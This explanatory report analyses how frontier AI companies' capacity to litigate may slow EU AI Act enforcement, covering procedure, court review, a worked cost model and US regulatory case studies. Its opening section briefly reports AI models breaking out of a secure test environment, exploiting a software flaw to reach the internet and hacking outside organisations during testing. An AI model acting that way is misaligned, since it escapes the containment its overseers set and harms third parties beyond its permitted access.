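# The Litigation Capacity of Frontier AI Companies and the Speed of AI Enforcement

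## What is litigation capacity, and how does a case against an AI company run?

Litigation capacity is the money, lawyers, experts and willingness a company can bring to contesting a regulator, both during the regulator's own procedure and afterwards in court. Banks and drug makers have long had it. Frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now have it too. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. A single body, the European Commission's AI Office, supervises the providers of these models in the EU. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026).

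One hypothesis is that regulators become cautious and slow when they face such companies under courts that examine their decisions closely. But a regulator may also be slow because it has too few people, because the politicians it answers to do not want a fight, because its procedure is slow against anybody, or because nobody is sure what the law covers. Any of these would slow a case even against a company that never hired an outside lawyer.

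Enforcement speed matters because AI systems can cause harm quickly. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during testing, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Enforcement against large technology companies is usually slower. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the example of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law taking effect, but none of its early cases led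 to a fine in the first year.

### One case from start to finish

Take an invented case. A regulator comes to suspect that a developer released a model without the risk assessment that the law requires.

The suspicion can come from a press report, a complaint, an employee, or the company's own disclosure. The Commission now runs a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for firms that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The company's cheapest defence is to argue, before the regulator has gathered any evidence, that the law does not cover the conduct. Euronews reported in October that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers them, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI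 must remain under human direction’*. The difficulty is that the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, citing the New York Times. If the company is right about scope, the case ends, and even if it is wrong, the regulator has had to settle the question before committing staff to the rest of the case.

The first formal step is often a request for information, in which a regulator demands documents or answers. A company can ask for more time, object that the questions are too broad, claim that documents are privileged or secret, or answer so narrowly that the regulator has to write again. It can also send far more material than the regulator can read. In EU competition law, a company can ignore a "simple" request without penalty, though it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. A request made by decision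 is binding, and the company can challenge it in court.

The regulator then begins the main investigation, which involves interviews, technical tests and sometimes inspections. In an AI case, the central evidence is the model itself, which the company holds. The two sides can therefore argue over which version the regulator may test, through what interface, for how long, and who does the testing. For instance, the European Commission's procedural rules for AI Act cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow a provider to object that an outside expert lacks independence.

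If the regulator still thinks it has found a breach, it sends the company preliminary findings, a written account of the alleged breach and the evidence for it. These findings are not binding, but they begin the most lawyer-intensive part of the case, because the company now has a right to see the file and to reply. AI Act procedure guarantees the company at least 21 days to reply. It also gives named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts access to the unredacted documents, and those advisers then have a week to ask for more. Other firms whose secrets are in the file may object to disclosure, which starts a side dispute. If a strong reply leads the regulator to change its allegations, it may have to issue new findings and hear the company again.

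These steps are legitimate, because a company accused of breaking the law ought to see the evidence and answer it. A regulator that skips them gives the company its best ground of appeal. But the same safeguard that protects an innocent company also helps one that is stalling, and it is hard to tell from outside which is which.

In many cases, the company offers commitments before the regulator reaches a decision. These are promises that the regulator makes binding, usually ending the case without a finding of breach. Christoph thinks commitments could produce real results "without years of litigation" if the AI Office uses them early and openly, but warns that vague assurances would teach providers the opposite lesson. Negotiating also takes time, and a company can draw it out for months by improving its offer slightly each time.

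Otherwise the regulator adopts a decision, which may find a breach, order a change and impose a fine. The company can then appeal. In the EU, a company challenges a Commission decision first in the General Court, and the loser can appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. If the judges annul the decision over a procedural fault, the regulator may have to repeat part of the case. The regulator is under some time pressure throughout, because it can no longer impose a fine once the limitation period has expired. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes that the AI Act's procedural rules include limitation periods.

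After a final ruling, the company still has to change what it does. It can comply narrowly and then dispute whether that satisfies the order, which can lead to a second case about compliance.

### What the court looks at, and what happens meanwhile

Judicial review is a court's check on whether a regulator's decision was lawful. The standard of review is how closely the court examines the decision, from checking for clear errors to deciding the whole case afresh. The table lists the main versions in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom. TFEU stands for the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

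| Route | What the court asks | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU annulment action (Article 263 TFEU) | Did the Commission lack competence, break an essential procedural rule, infringe EU law or misuse its powers? | Annul the decision, in whole or in part |
| EU "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines (Article 261 TFEU) | Is the amount right? | Cancel, cut or raise the fine, where the law in question grants this power, as the AI Act does |
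| US review under the Administrative Procedure Act | Was the agency's action "arbitrary" or "capricious", or otherwise unlawful? | Set the action aside, usually returning the matter to the agency |
| US trial *de novo* | Has the agency proved its case on evidence that the court hears for itself? | Decide facts and law afresh |
| UK judicial review | Did the regulator act lawfully, rationally and fairly? | Quash the decision, usually returning it to the regulator |
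| UK full-merits appeal | Was the decision right? | Substitute its own decision |

Stricter court review can slow enforcement or speed it up. A regulator that expects a court to rehear everything has reason to prepare longer, but a court with power over the merits can correct a mistake and finish the case. A court that can only quash the decision sends the case back to an earlier stage. EU courts fall between the two. They traditionally leave the Commission some room in complex technical and economic assessments, but they check whether the evidence is accurate and supports the conclusion. They can also replace the Commission's fine with their own figure.

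Suspensive effect, the rule in some legal systems that a decision or fine does not bind while an appeal is pending, may matter more for safety than the standard of review. Under Article 278 TFEU, a decision remains binding while a company challenges it in the EU courts, unless the judges order a stay because they think the circumstances require it. To get a stay, the company has to show that its case is at least arguable and that waiting for judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. The court weighs that harm against the interests on the other side.

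A company that loses before the Commission must in principle comply at once, even if its appeal lasts for years. In practice, companies can delay paying fines. The Commission lets a company that appeals cover its fine with a bank guarantee until the judgment, and under Irish law a data protection fine is not payable until a court confirms it. An order to withdraw an unsafe model has no equivalent of a bank guarantee, so the company must withdraw the model unless it wins a stay.

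Regulators can sometimes act before any of this through interim measures, which are temporary orders made before a full finding to prevent serious harm. A company can also contest those in court.

### Four ways to measure speed

Enforcement speed is the time from a suspected breach to each of four events: the first formal step, a binding decision, a final court ruling, and changed conduct. These times need to be measured separately, because very different cases can have the same overall duration.

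Suppose two regulators each investigate an AI company. Each sends a request for information one month after the suspicion arises, adopts a decision after two years and wins in the highest court after six. The first company, anticipating the outcome, fixes its model in month three. The second obtains a stay and changes nothing until the final judgment. Both cases take six years, but the public is exposed to the risk for three months in the first and for all six years in the second.

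Averages can also mislead because some cases are missing values. A case that ends in commitments may never reach a court, so it has no value for (c). A case still running has no final value for any stage it has not reached. Running cases tend to be the long ones, so an average over finished cases makes a regulator look faster than it is.

The measured speed of enforcement also depends on the starting date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Three weeks is a fair measure of how soon the office used its new powers, but it would be a poor measure of the response to a hack in July, when the office could not yet compel anyone to answer.

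The four counts also help to separate the explanations, up to a point. If fear of court makes regulators cautious, the effect should show up as delay before the decision, between (a) and (b), and as cases that never start. The time from (b) to (c) is the litigation itself, which depends on how busy the judges are as well as how hard the company fights. But a shortage of staff also lengthens the time from (a) to (b), so timing alone isn't enough to distinguish fear of court from understaffing.

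### The resources on each side

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's account of the company's 2 November securities filing. Alphabet, Google's parent, is far larger. Christoph calculates that the AI Act's maximum fine for model providers, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, which implies annual turnover above €300 billion.

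Revenue is a crude measure of litigation capacity. A company's legal budget, in-house lawyers and outside firms would measure it more directly. Revenue also isn't spare cash, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. Still, the possible fine is large enough to explain why a large company would fund its defence. Against a €9 billion penalty, a €50 million defence pays for itself if it lowers the expected fine by a little over half a percent.

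The figures on the public side are better documented, though they do not all count the same thing. The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers took effect, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer by Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen that Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people in late July, and Uuk, again citing the New York Times, put the safety unit at about 40 in the autumn. McNeil reports that the Commission was adding 38 people to the office to monitor AI companies. If all 38 were in addition to the 140, the office would have close to 180 staff.

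The larger total overstates the office's enforcement capacity, because the European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, several of which exist to promote research, innovation or the use of AI in fields such as health. The staff includes lawyers, but the Commission does not say how many. However, the Commission's central Legal Service represents the office in court, and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can help with technical questions.

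Outside estimates of the staff needed are well above current numbers. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the present safety unit, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same work. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 for the safety and compliance units together, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Transformer also cites a budget figure of €46.5 million for the office from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would cover that in about seven hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models but has no law to enforce, started with £100 million and had around 250 people by August 2025.

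More money would not fix all of this. Job postings that Transformer looked at offered between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Hires must also be EU citizens, and recruitment takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. In November 2025 the Commission still planned to recruit another 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement, according to *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

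These hiring problems support the weak-resources explanation for any slowness at the AI Office, because pay scales and citizenship rules would hold the office back even if no company ever sued. The shortage also makes a company's litigation capacity more effective, because a team of 40 that has to answer arguments about scope, file access and expert independence has fewer people left to examine models, and the company can afford to raise all of them.

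## How could a company's readiness to sue slow a regulator down?

When a company sues, the regulator can be delayed by the months or years that judges take to decide the case. The prospect of a lawsuit can also slow a regulator down, because a regulator that expects one may spend longer preparing its decision so that it will survive in court. It may instead try to avoid a lawsuit by dropping the case, narrowing it or settling it on easy terms.

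Time in court is the easiest delay to measure because courts record their dates. Even when a decision remains binding during an appeal, as it normally does in EU law, the appeal slows the regulator's other work because the officials defending the decision have less time for new cases.

To prepare for a lawsuit, the regulator commissions another expert report, reruns a test, or drafts answers to objections that nobody has raised yet. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a delay comes from this preparation, ordinary thoroughness, or a backlog.

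Avoidance is even harder to detect, because regulators rarely publish the cases they decide not to bring. A regulator may also open a case but pursue only the easiest allegation, or accept commitments from the company, which the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025) calls "in effect, a settlement" under the Digital Services Act. Some settlements are good outcomes because they change conduct sooner than a judgment would. A settlement counts as avoidance only if the regulator accepted less than it would have from a company that could not fight, and that hypothetical settlement can't be observed.

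### What makes the threat credible

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), by the American legal scholar Marc Galanter, is the classic account of why resources matter in court. It divides litigants into "one-shotters" and "repeat players". Someone suing over a car accident is a one-shotter, and the insurance company on the other side is a repeat player. A repeat player expects many similar cases, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the money to pursue its long-run interests. It knows the procedure, has specialists, and can accept losing some cases if its strategy works over the whole series.

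Two of the advantages Galanter lists matter to regulators. A repeat player wants to keep its reputation as a fighter, so the other side believes it when it refuses to back down. It can also "play for rules", settling cases that would probably produce a bad precedent and fighting those that would produce a good one. Galanter cites a study of car manufacturers and their dealers, in which a manufacturer could sensibly spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted a favourable reading of the law for later cases. A regulator that judges a company's willingness to fight by the fine alone will therefore underestimate that willingness.

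But regulators are repeat players too, and Galanter treats a dispute between an agency and a firm it regulates as a contest between two repeat players. He expected repeat players to litigate little against each other, since each wants to go on doing business. Government is an exception because neither side can walk away, so neither can use the threat of leaving that normally keeps business partners out of court. An agency's definition of success is also open to argument, so a company may hope that a judge will change it. Galanter predicted heavy spending on legal argument, many appeals and fast-growing case law in such contests, but he did not predict that the company would usually win. In the figures he quotes, the US government took a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs.

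Frontier AI companies only partly fit the description of a repeat player. Google has been in dispute with the Commission over competition law for years, but OpenAI and Anthropic have little history with the AI Office, whose enforcement powers date only from August 2026. The stakes of a single case are also high if the regulator might order a company to withdraw its main model. The newer companies can hire experienced lawyers, who, as Galanter points out, are themselves repeat players. Epp, in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" and Its Heirs* (1999), sees a tension in Galanter's article between the claim that richer parties do better and the explanation that they do better through repeat play. The difference matters for a young company with billions in revenue, because it has the money but not yet the record of suing that would make a regulator wary.

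### Preparing for every objection

The best-known argument that courts make agencies over-prepare is in McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). "Ossification" refers to the stiffening of the process American agencies use to make rules. McGarity recalls in an article for the Center for Progressive Reform that he borrowed the word from E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

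The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out a simple process for making rules. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public, and issues the final rule with "a concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. But courts may set aside an arbitrary rule, and over time they came to take a "hard look" at the agency's reasons. An agency can now lose because it failed to answer an objection in the comments, and it cannot know which objection a judge will care about. It therefore has to answer all objections that might persuade a court, "no matter how ridiculous they may appear to agency staff", as McGarity put it in a line quoted in Seidenfeld's *Demystifying Deossification* (1997). McGarity thought that agencies were starting to look for ways to avoid rulemaking altogether. Seidenfeld gives the example of the US road safety agency, which turned to recalling defective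 cars after its attempts at safety rules had failed.

A company's money matters because every additional objection makes more work for the agency. Shapiro and Murphy, in *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (2016), argue that strict review encourages regulated parties to bloat the process. Phillips and Moffa, in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review* (2026), describe the response as a ratchet, with agencies putting more resources into each successive justification. Their main example is a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule on how companies disclose purchases of their own shares. The final document was 209 pages long, and 179 of those pages justified the rule and replied to comments. A federal appeals court still struck the rule down in a 26-page opinion, finding that the agency had not answered comments or weighed costs and benefits properly.

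Seidenfeld points out that Congress and the White House, as well as judges, slowed rulemaking by requiring studies, including cost-benefit analyses of major rules, and that the EPA lacked the resources to issue all the rules its statutes required. By April 1988 it had met only 15 of 66 deadlines under the main hazardous-waste law. Yackee and Yackee (2012) complained in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* that ossification had long been widely believed but little tested.

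McGarity's argument also concerns general rules rather than enforcement cases. In an enforcement case, the regulator usually faces one main opponent and can learn from its reply to the preliminary findings which objections to expect. But that opponent may have billions at stake and can spend its whole legal budget fighting one decision.

### A worked example

A small made-up model illustrates how these pressures combine. It is not based on any published study, and its numbers are arbitrary. In the model, a regulator has found what it thinks is a dangerous breach and must choose how many months, t, to prepare before issuing a decision. If it acts at once, its chance of losing in court is q, which is higher against a company with more litigation capacity. Preparing for t months lowers that chance to q·e^(−t/12), so each year of preparation cuts it to a little over a third of its previous value.

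Waiting has a cost, h, for every month in which the conduct continues. If no decision ever stands, the public suffers a harm V, which is set at 100. The regulator may also suffer a cost of its own when it loses, L, in the form of embarrassment, legal bills and damaged careers. It chooses t to make the following sum as small as possible:

h·t + (V + L)·q·e^(−t/12)

The best preparation time is t = 12·ln((V + L)·q / 12h), or zero if that is negative. If the lowest possible total is above 100, the regulator does better by bringing no case, which gives a total of 100. In the table, q is 0.3 for the weak opponent and 0.8 for the strong one.

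| Situation | Opponent | Best preparation | Chance of winning | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case (h = 2), L = 0 | Weak | 2.7 months | 76% | 29 | Decision |
| | Strong | 14.4 months | 76% | 53 | Decision |
| Ordinary case (h = 2), L = 100 | Weak | 11.0 months | 88% | 46 | Decision |
| | Strong | 22.8 months | 88% | 70 | Decision |
| Urgent case (h = 8), L = 0 | Weak | None | 70% | 30 | Immediate decision |
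| | Strong | None | 20% | 80 | Immediate decision |
| Urgent case (h = 8), L = 100 | Weak | None | 70% | 60 | Immediate decision |
| | Strong | 6.1 months | 52% | 145 | No case |

In the ordinary case, the regulator takes about a year longer against the strong company, even though nobody has sued yet and the regulator cares only about the public. It wins 76% of the time against both companies, so its court record would not show that it treats them differently. The win rates match because the regulator keeps preparing until one more month of delay would do as much harm as the month's work would do good. At that point, its chance of losing is 12h/(V + L), whoever the opponent is.

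Research on litigation gives a more general reason to distrust win rates. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) reviews four decades of work on that argument. The evidence has largely confirmed it, but Priest and Klein's more famous prediction, that plaintiffs would win about half of trials, has held up poorly. Klerman and Lee also reject the idea that win rates reveal nothing, and the model supports them on this. In the model, the regulator's success rate rises to 88% when the regulator dreads losing, so an unusually good record in court may be a sign of timidity.

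Phillips and Moffa report that longer justifications have no significant link to survival in court, and that about 45% of the challenged EPA rules in Moffa's sample from 1972 to 2022 failed. The first finding is awkward for the ossification argument, but it does not settle whether longer justifications help. In the model, preparation helps in every case, yet a researcher comparing the weak and strong opponents would find no link between preparation and winning, because the regulator prepares most for the cases it is likeliest to lose.

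Urgency changes the regulator's decision more than the strength of its opponent does. When L = 0, meaning the regulator does not fear losing for its own sake, it brings the urgent case at once even against the strong company. It will lose four times out of five, but a 20% chance of stopping the harm is better than none. Once L passes about 25, a quarter of the harm to the public, the urgent case against the strong company is no longer worth bringing. The ordinary case against that company remains worth bringing until L is above 600.

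A regulator might well have a large L. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models officials who want to do a good job but also want to look competent. A company can promise to publicise officials' mistakes when they are tough and to keep quiet when they are generous. Less able officials then choose generous decisions too often, to hide their errors. Leaver's "squawk" is public criticism rather than a lawsuit, but a regulator that loses in court is also criticised publicly, by a judge.

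### What the example leaves out

The model counts the harm from waiting even when the regulator loses, although V already covers that harm. Counting it only when the regulator wins makes little difference. In the ordinary case with L = 0, the win rates become about 79% against the weak company and 75% against the strong one. In the urgent case that the regulator drops, the best total falls from 145 to about 120, which is still high enough that the regulator drops it.

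Other omissions matter more. The company in the model never acts, whereas a real one would respond to a better-prepared case by spending more on its defence or quietly fixing the problem. The model leaves out the time a case spends in court. It also leaves out interim measures and commitments, so the regulator can only issue a full decision or give up. The regulator handles one case at a time, is assumed to know q, and doesn't time its decisions for political reasons. Potter, however, argues in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay* (2017) that American agencies speed up some rules and slow down others depending on what the president, Congress and the courts might do to them.

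The model's largest omission is the possibility that the regulator is wrong about the breach. When a court correctly annuls a decision against an innocent company, the model counts that as a loss.

### Why litigation may not slow enforcement

A lawsuit can speed up later cases. Once a court has ruled on whether the AI Act covers testing before release, which is already in dispute over the summer's hacks, regulators don't need to spend months on it again. Galanter predicts that case law between repeat players will grow quickly, which supports this. But the effect is weaker if companies play for rules, as he also describes, because a company can settle the case that would have given regulators a useful ruling and fight the one whose facts are awkward for them.

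Precedent also affects which cases a regulator brings. Suppose that winning the urgent case the regulator dropped would also set a precedent worth 100. The case is now worth bringing, but only after about 11 months of preparation, because more depends on winning. That delay is fine for building up the law but poor for stopping an urgent harm.

Companies also have reasons not to fight. A frontier AI company will have new models under the AI Office's supervision for years, and its customers may read a published finding of breach. According to Klerman and Lee's review, a defendant with more to lose than the plaintiff has to gain tends to settle its weak cases, so plaintiffs win less than half of the trials that remain. The evidence partly confirms this. The AI companies with the most to lose might therefore give way fastest when they are plainly in the wrong. They would then use their litigation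 capacity mainly in doubtful cases, where a long argument is more defensible.

Another objection is that the extra preparation benefits everyone. Seidenfeld (1999), in *Bending the Rules*, accepts that cumbersome procedures can stop an agency from reacting in time, but argues that courts should still review agencies' reasoning to protect against domination by interest groups, undue political influence and officials' own peculiar values. An agency that must explain itself may also discover that it was wrong. This is a strong argument for ordinary cases, where a few more months do little harm. It is weaker when the harm is growing by the week, which is when the regulator in the model does best to skip the preparation.

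### Telling the explanations apart

The table gives observations that would separate fear of court from the other possible reasons for a regulator's slowness.

| Explanation | Whom the regulator is slow against | What speeds it up | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of litigation | Companies with money and a record of suing | Less intensive court review, or a court victory on a similar point | Very long files, narrow allegations, few defeats in court |
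| Lack of staff | Everybody | More people | Cases that nobody has touched for months, missed deadlines, weak decisions |
| Lack of will | Companies with political protection, including those that never sue | New leadership or a change in politics | Finished drafts held back, pauses that coincide with political events |
| Unclear law | Anybody, under the unclear provision only | Guidance or a first ruling | Long arguments about scope, normal speed under older provisions |

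There is some evidence in Europe for each of the rival explanations. The European Court of Auditors' *The Commission's EU merger control and antitrust proceedings* (2020) found that limited resources constrained the Commission's competition work. On political will, the economic think tank Bruegel describes a Commission under pressure to go easier on American technology companies for fear of US retaliation. The Parliament Magazine's *Blackmail or realpolitik?* reports that Brussels froze a fine against a large technology company as President Trump attacked the EU's digital rules. A pause like that has nothing to do with the judges, but in a table of case durations it would look the same as a pause for extra legal checks.

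Companies with large legal budgets also tend to have complicated products, more documents and more political friends, so comparing fast and slow cases is not enough to show that the threat of a lawsuit caused a delay. A change that affects only one of these possible causes would be better evidence. If judges begin to review one type of decision more closely, and the regulator slows down on that type alone, fear of court is the likely reason. If a regulator hires 40 people and its cases against small companies speed up while those against large ones do not, staffing was only part of the problem. Internal files could provide more direct evidence, such as a memo advising officials to drop an allegation because it might not survive an appeal.

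Leaver's study tests two explanations of regulators' behaviour by comparing American state commissions that set electricity prices. If companies capture regulators through bribes or favours, longer terms of office should make a commission less likely to review prices when a utility's costs are falling, because companies gain more from influencing a regulator who stays longer. If regulators are only avoiding criticism, longer terms should make reviews more likely. Commissions with longer terms reviewed prices more often in those periods. Averaged over the range of costs, moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with a rise of about six percentage points in the yearly chance of a review, and an extra year of term was associated with a saving of about $20 a year for an average household. The study concerns price reviews and public criticism, so it does not show that lawsuits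 frighten safety regulators, but its method of finding a fact about which two explanations make opposite predictions still applies.

Some cases will be slowed or dropped for more than one reason. Unclear law makes a rich opponent more dangerous because it raises the chance of losing in court. A staff shortage also compounds the fear of court. In the model's ordinary case against the strong company, the best total is about 73 if the team is so small that preparation takes twice as long, but losing does the regulator no harm. It is about 70 if the team is fully staffed but the regulator dreads losing (L = 100). The case goes ahead with either problem alone, but with both the total is about 106 and the regulator drops the case.

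## Has fear of court made other safety agencies slow?

Outside competition policy, most research on this question comes from the United States, and most of it concerns rulemaking rather than enforcement. An agency can be timid about writing rules and bold about enforcing them, or the reverse, so findings about rulemaking do not directly apply to a case against a single company.

### Inspections of nuclear plants

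*Flexing Muscle*, by the political scientists Gordon and Hafer (2005), is the research closest to the problem of a rich company facing one regulator. It starts from the fact that a regulator can choose how closely to watch each firm but cannot see how hard the firm would fight, although it can see the firm's political spending.

In Gordon and Hafer's model, a company that would resist the agency has more reason to show its strength through political spending than a company that would give way. If the second company does not find this spending worth copying, the agency can treat heavy spending as a warning that the company will dispute whatever inspectors find. Each inspection is then worth less to the agency, so it inspects less, and the company complies less because it is under less scrutiny. They show that this can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its behaviour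 alone. The model also predicts that firms with publicly visible problems will cut their political spending, perhaps because the agency has to investigate a public fault whatever the firm has spent.

They tested the model on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections of 63 privately operated plants, using the political spending of the plants' parent companies. They found strong evidence that large donors complied less and were monitored less, and weaker evidence for the predicted cut in spending. Fewer inspections alone might mean that inspectors visit well-run plants less often, but in that case the large donors should have complied better.

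The sample is small, and effectively smaller still because several plants can share a parent company. Compliance is also hard to measure where inspectors look less. More importantly, Gordon and Hafer have in mind a fight in politics rather than in court. Van Orden (2022) finds the wider evidence on whether firms buy favourable regulation scarce and mixed. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) found a similar pattern without corporate money. Public bodies broke American clean air and drinking water laws more often than private firms did, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. Konisky and Teodoro attribute this partly to public bodies' prospects of appealing politically against the regulator. Both this study and Gordon and Hafer's show regulators avoiding some enforcement, but lack of political will explains this at least as well as fear of judges does.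 Neither study measures how long a case takes.

### Did American rulemaking slow down?

McGarity popularized the argument that courts slow agencies by making them over-prepare. This argument is easier to test because agencies publish their rules with dates. Yackee and Yackee collected all 2,792 rules that the US Department of the Interior proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990. They chose Interior, which covers parks, wildlife, public land and mining, because its main agencies existed throughout the period. The EPA was created only in 1970, too late for a before-and-after comparison. They compared the years up to 1975 with the years after, when closer court review and new White House checks were supposed to have taken hold.

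| Measure | Up to 1975 | 1976 to 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rules per year (from 1955) | 72 | 111 |
| Final rules per year (from 1955) | 62 | 94 |
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Finished within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Finished within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

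The two timing rows leave out proposals that the department abandoned. Interior was clearly slower after 1975, but it wrote more rules and abandoned proposals no more often. Only 17 rules in the whole set took five years or longer. Yackee and Yackee also looked for a shift from rules to informal substitutes, such as press releases and internal orders, and did not find one.

Some of the extra time went into preparation that is hard to object to, such as answering the public's comments. In a typical rule from 1959, the department stated that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". A 1986 rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, included nearly 6,000 words summarizing and answering comments. Other delays had little to do with judges. Even after 1975, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but it finished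 fewer than 60% of its rules under the Endangered Species Act of 1973 that quickly. Those rules require a lot of scientific evidence.

Yackee and Yackee time each rule from its published proposal, so they miss any extra months an agency spends preparing it, when fear of court might have the most effect. They also miss the rules an agency never proposed. The Interior Department may also be the wrong one to study, since complaints about ossification centre on agencies with more technical or more contested rules. McGarity told them over dinner that his claim was that rulemaking is worse than it should be, not worse than it was. They suspect this claim may not be testable. Richard Pierce, a law professor who replied to them, proposed judging delay by the opinions of people who know the agencies well, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. Many such people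 do think the problem is serious, but Yackee and Yackee had set out to check that belief.

Yackee and Yackee's earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covers all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. They found that procedural constraints did not unduly slow agencies and may even have sped rules up, although this effect may fade or reverse as a proposal ages. Their explanation is that extra procedure may lead agencies to focus on the rules that politicians care about. Economically significant rules were no more likely to be delayed than others, which weakens the argument that only important rules get stuck.

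In their 2010 interviews with Interior officials, some rule writers called the department's legal office a "black hole" in which drafts vanished for months or years, partly because its lawyers put lawsuits ahead of reviewing rules. This is direct evidence, which the dates could not provide, that time spent in court slows an agency's other work, including work nobody is contesting. It is also evidence of a shortage of lawyers, so hiring more would help even if companies sued just as often.

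### Workplace safety standards

The ossification argument looks much stronger at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes American workplace safety standards. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, studied the standards OSHA developed between 1981 and 2010. Its report *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that they took 15 months to 19 years to develop, and more than seven years on average. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reports that OSHA's process took about 50% longer than the EPA's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's.

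Experts and officials gave GAO three main reasons for OSHA's slowness: more procedural requirements, shifting priorities and a rigorous standard of judicial review. Courts ask whether "substantial evidence" supports an OSHA standard, traditionally a more demanding test than the "arbitrary or capricious" one that most agencies face. GAO's sources disagreed about whether the courts had made OSHA timid. Several experts thought that defeats had created a culture of trying to make standards safe from any future challenge. Agency officials denied aiming for "bulletproof" standards, because "they know they're going to be sued, no matter what", as EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports. This denial is not very convincing, because a regulator that is certain to be sued still has good reason to prepare for the lawsuit. The regulator in the worked example prepares even though its decisions always go to court.

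A GAO official admitted that in some cases the auditors could not tell why OSHA took so long. The range of durations is another reason for caution. All the standards came from one agency under one statute, yet some took over ten times as long as others. Court review may raise the average, but something else must explain much of the variation. GAO's sources said one cause was a decision to concentrate on a single standard, which drew attention away from several others and suggests that staff was limited.

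GAO's finding about emergency standards is more relevant to urgent AI risks. OSHA can issue an emergency temporary standard without the usual process, but as of 2012 it had not done so since 1983 because it found the legally required evidence too hard to compile, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *GAO Says OSHA Takes Too Long to Develop Safety Standards* (2012). Instead, it enforced employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, and educated employers. OSHA did not issue another emergency standard until 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the most ambitious of the pandemic standards, which required large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested. The statute is partly responsible for OSHA's reluctance because it sets a high bar, but courts decide whether the agency has met it.

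### The asbestos ban

Yackee and Yackee cite research by William Jordan suggesting that agencies often still get the policy they wanted after a court sends a rule back. The EPA's asbestos ban was an exception.

In July 1989 the EPA banned most products containing asbestos under section 6 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which allowed it to restrict chemicals that pose an unreasonable risk. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The statute required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection, and the judges held that the agency had not properly weighed less restrictive options, such as warning labels or limits on use. They also objected to the cost, since by the EPA's own figures banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over 13 years for between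 $128 million and $227 million. A follow-up ruling kept the ban only for products that were no longer being made or imported when the EPA issued the rule, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

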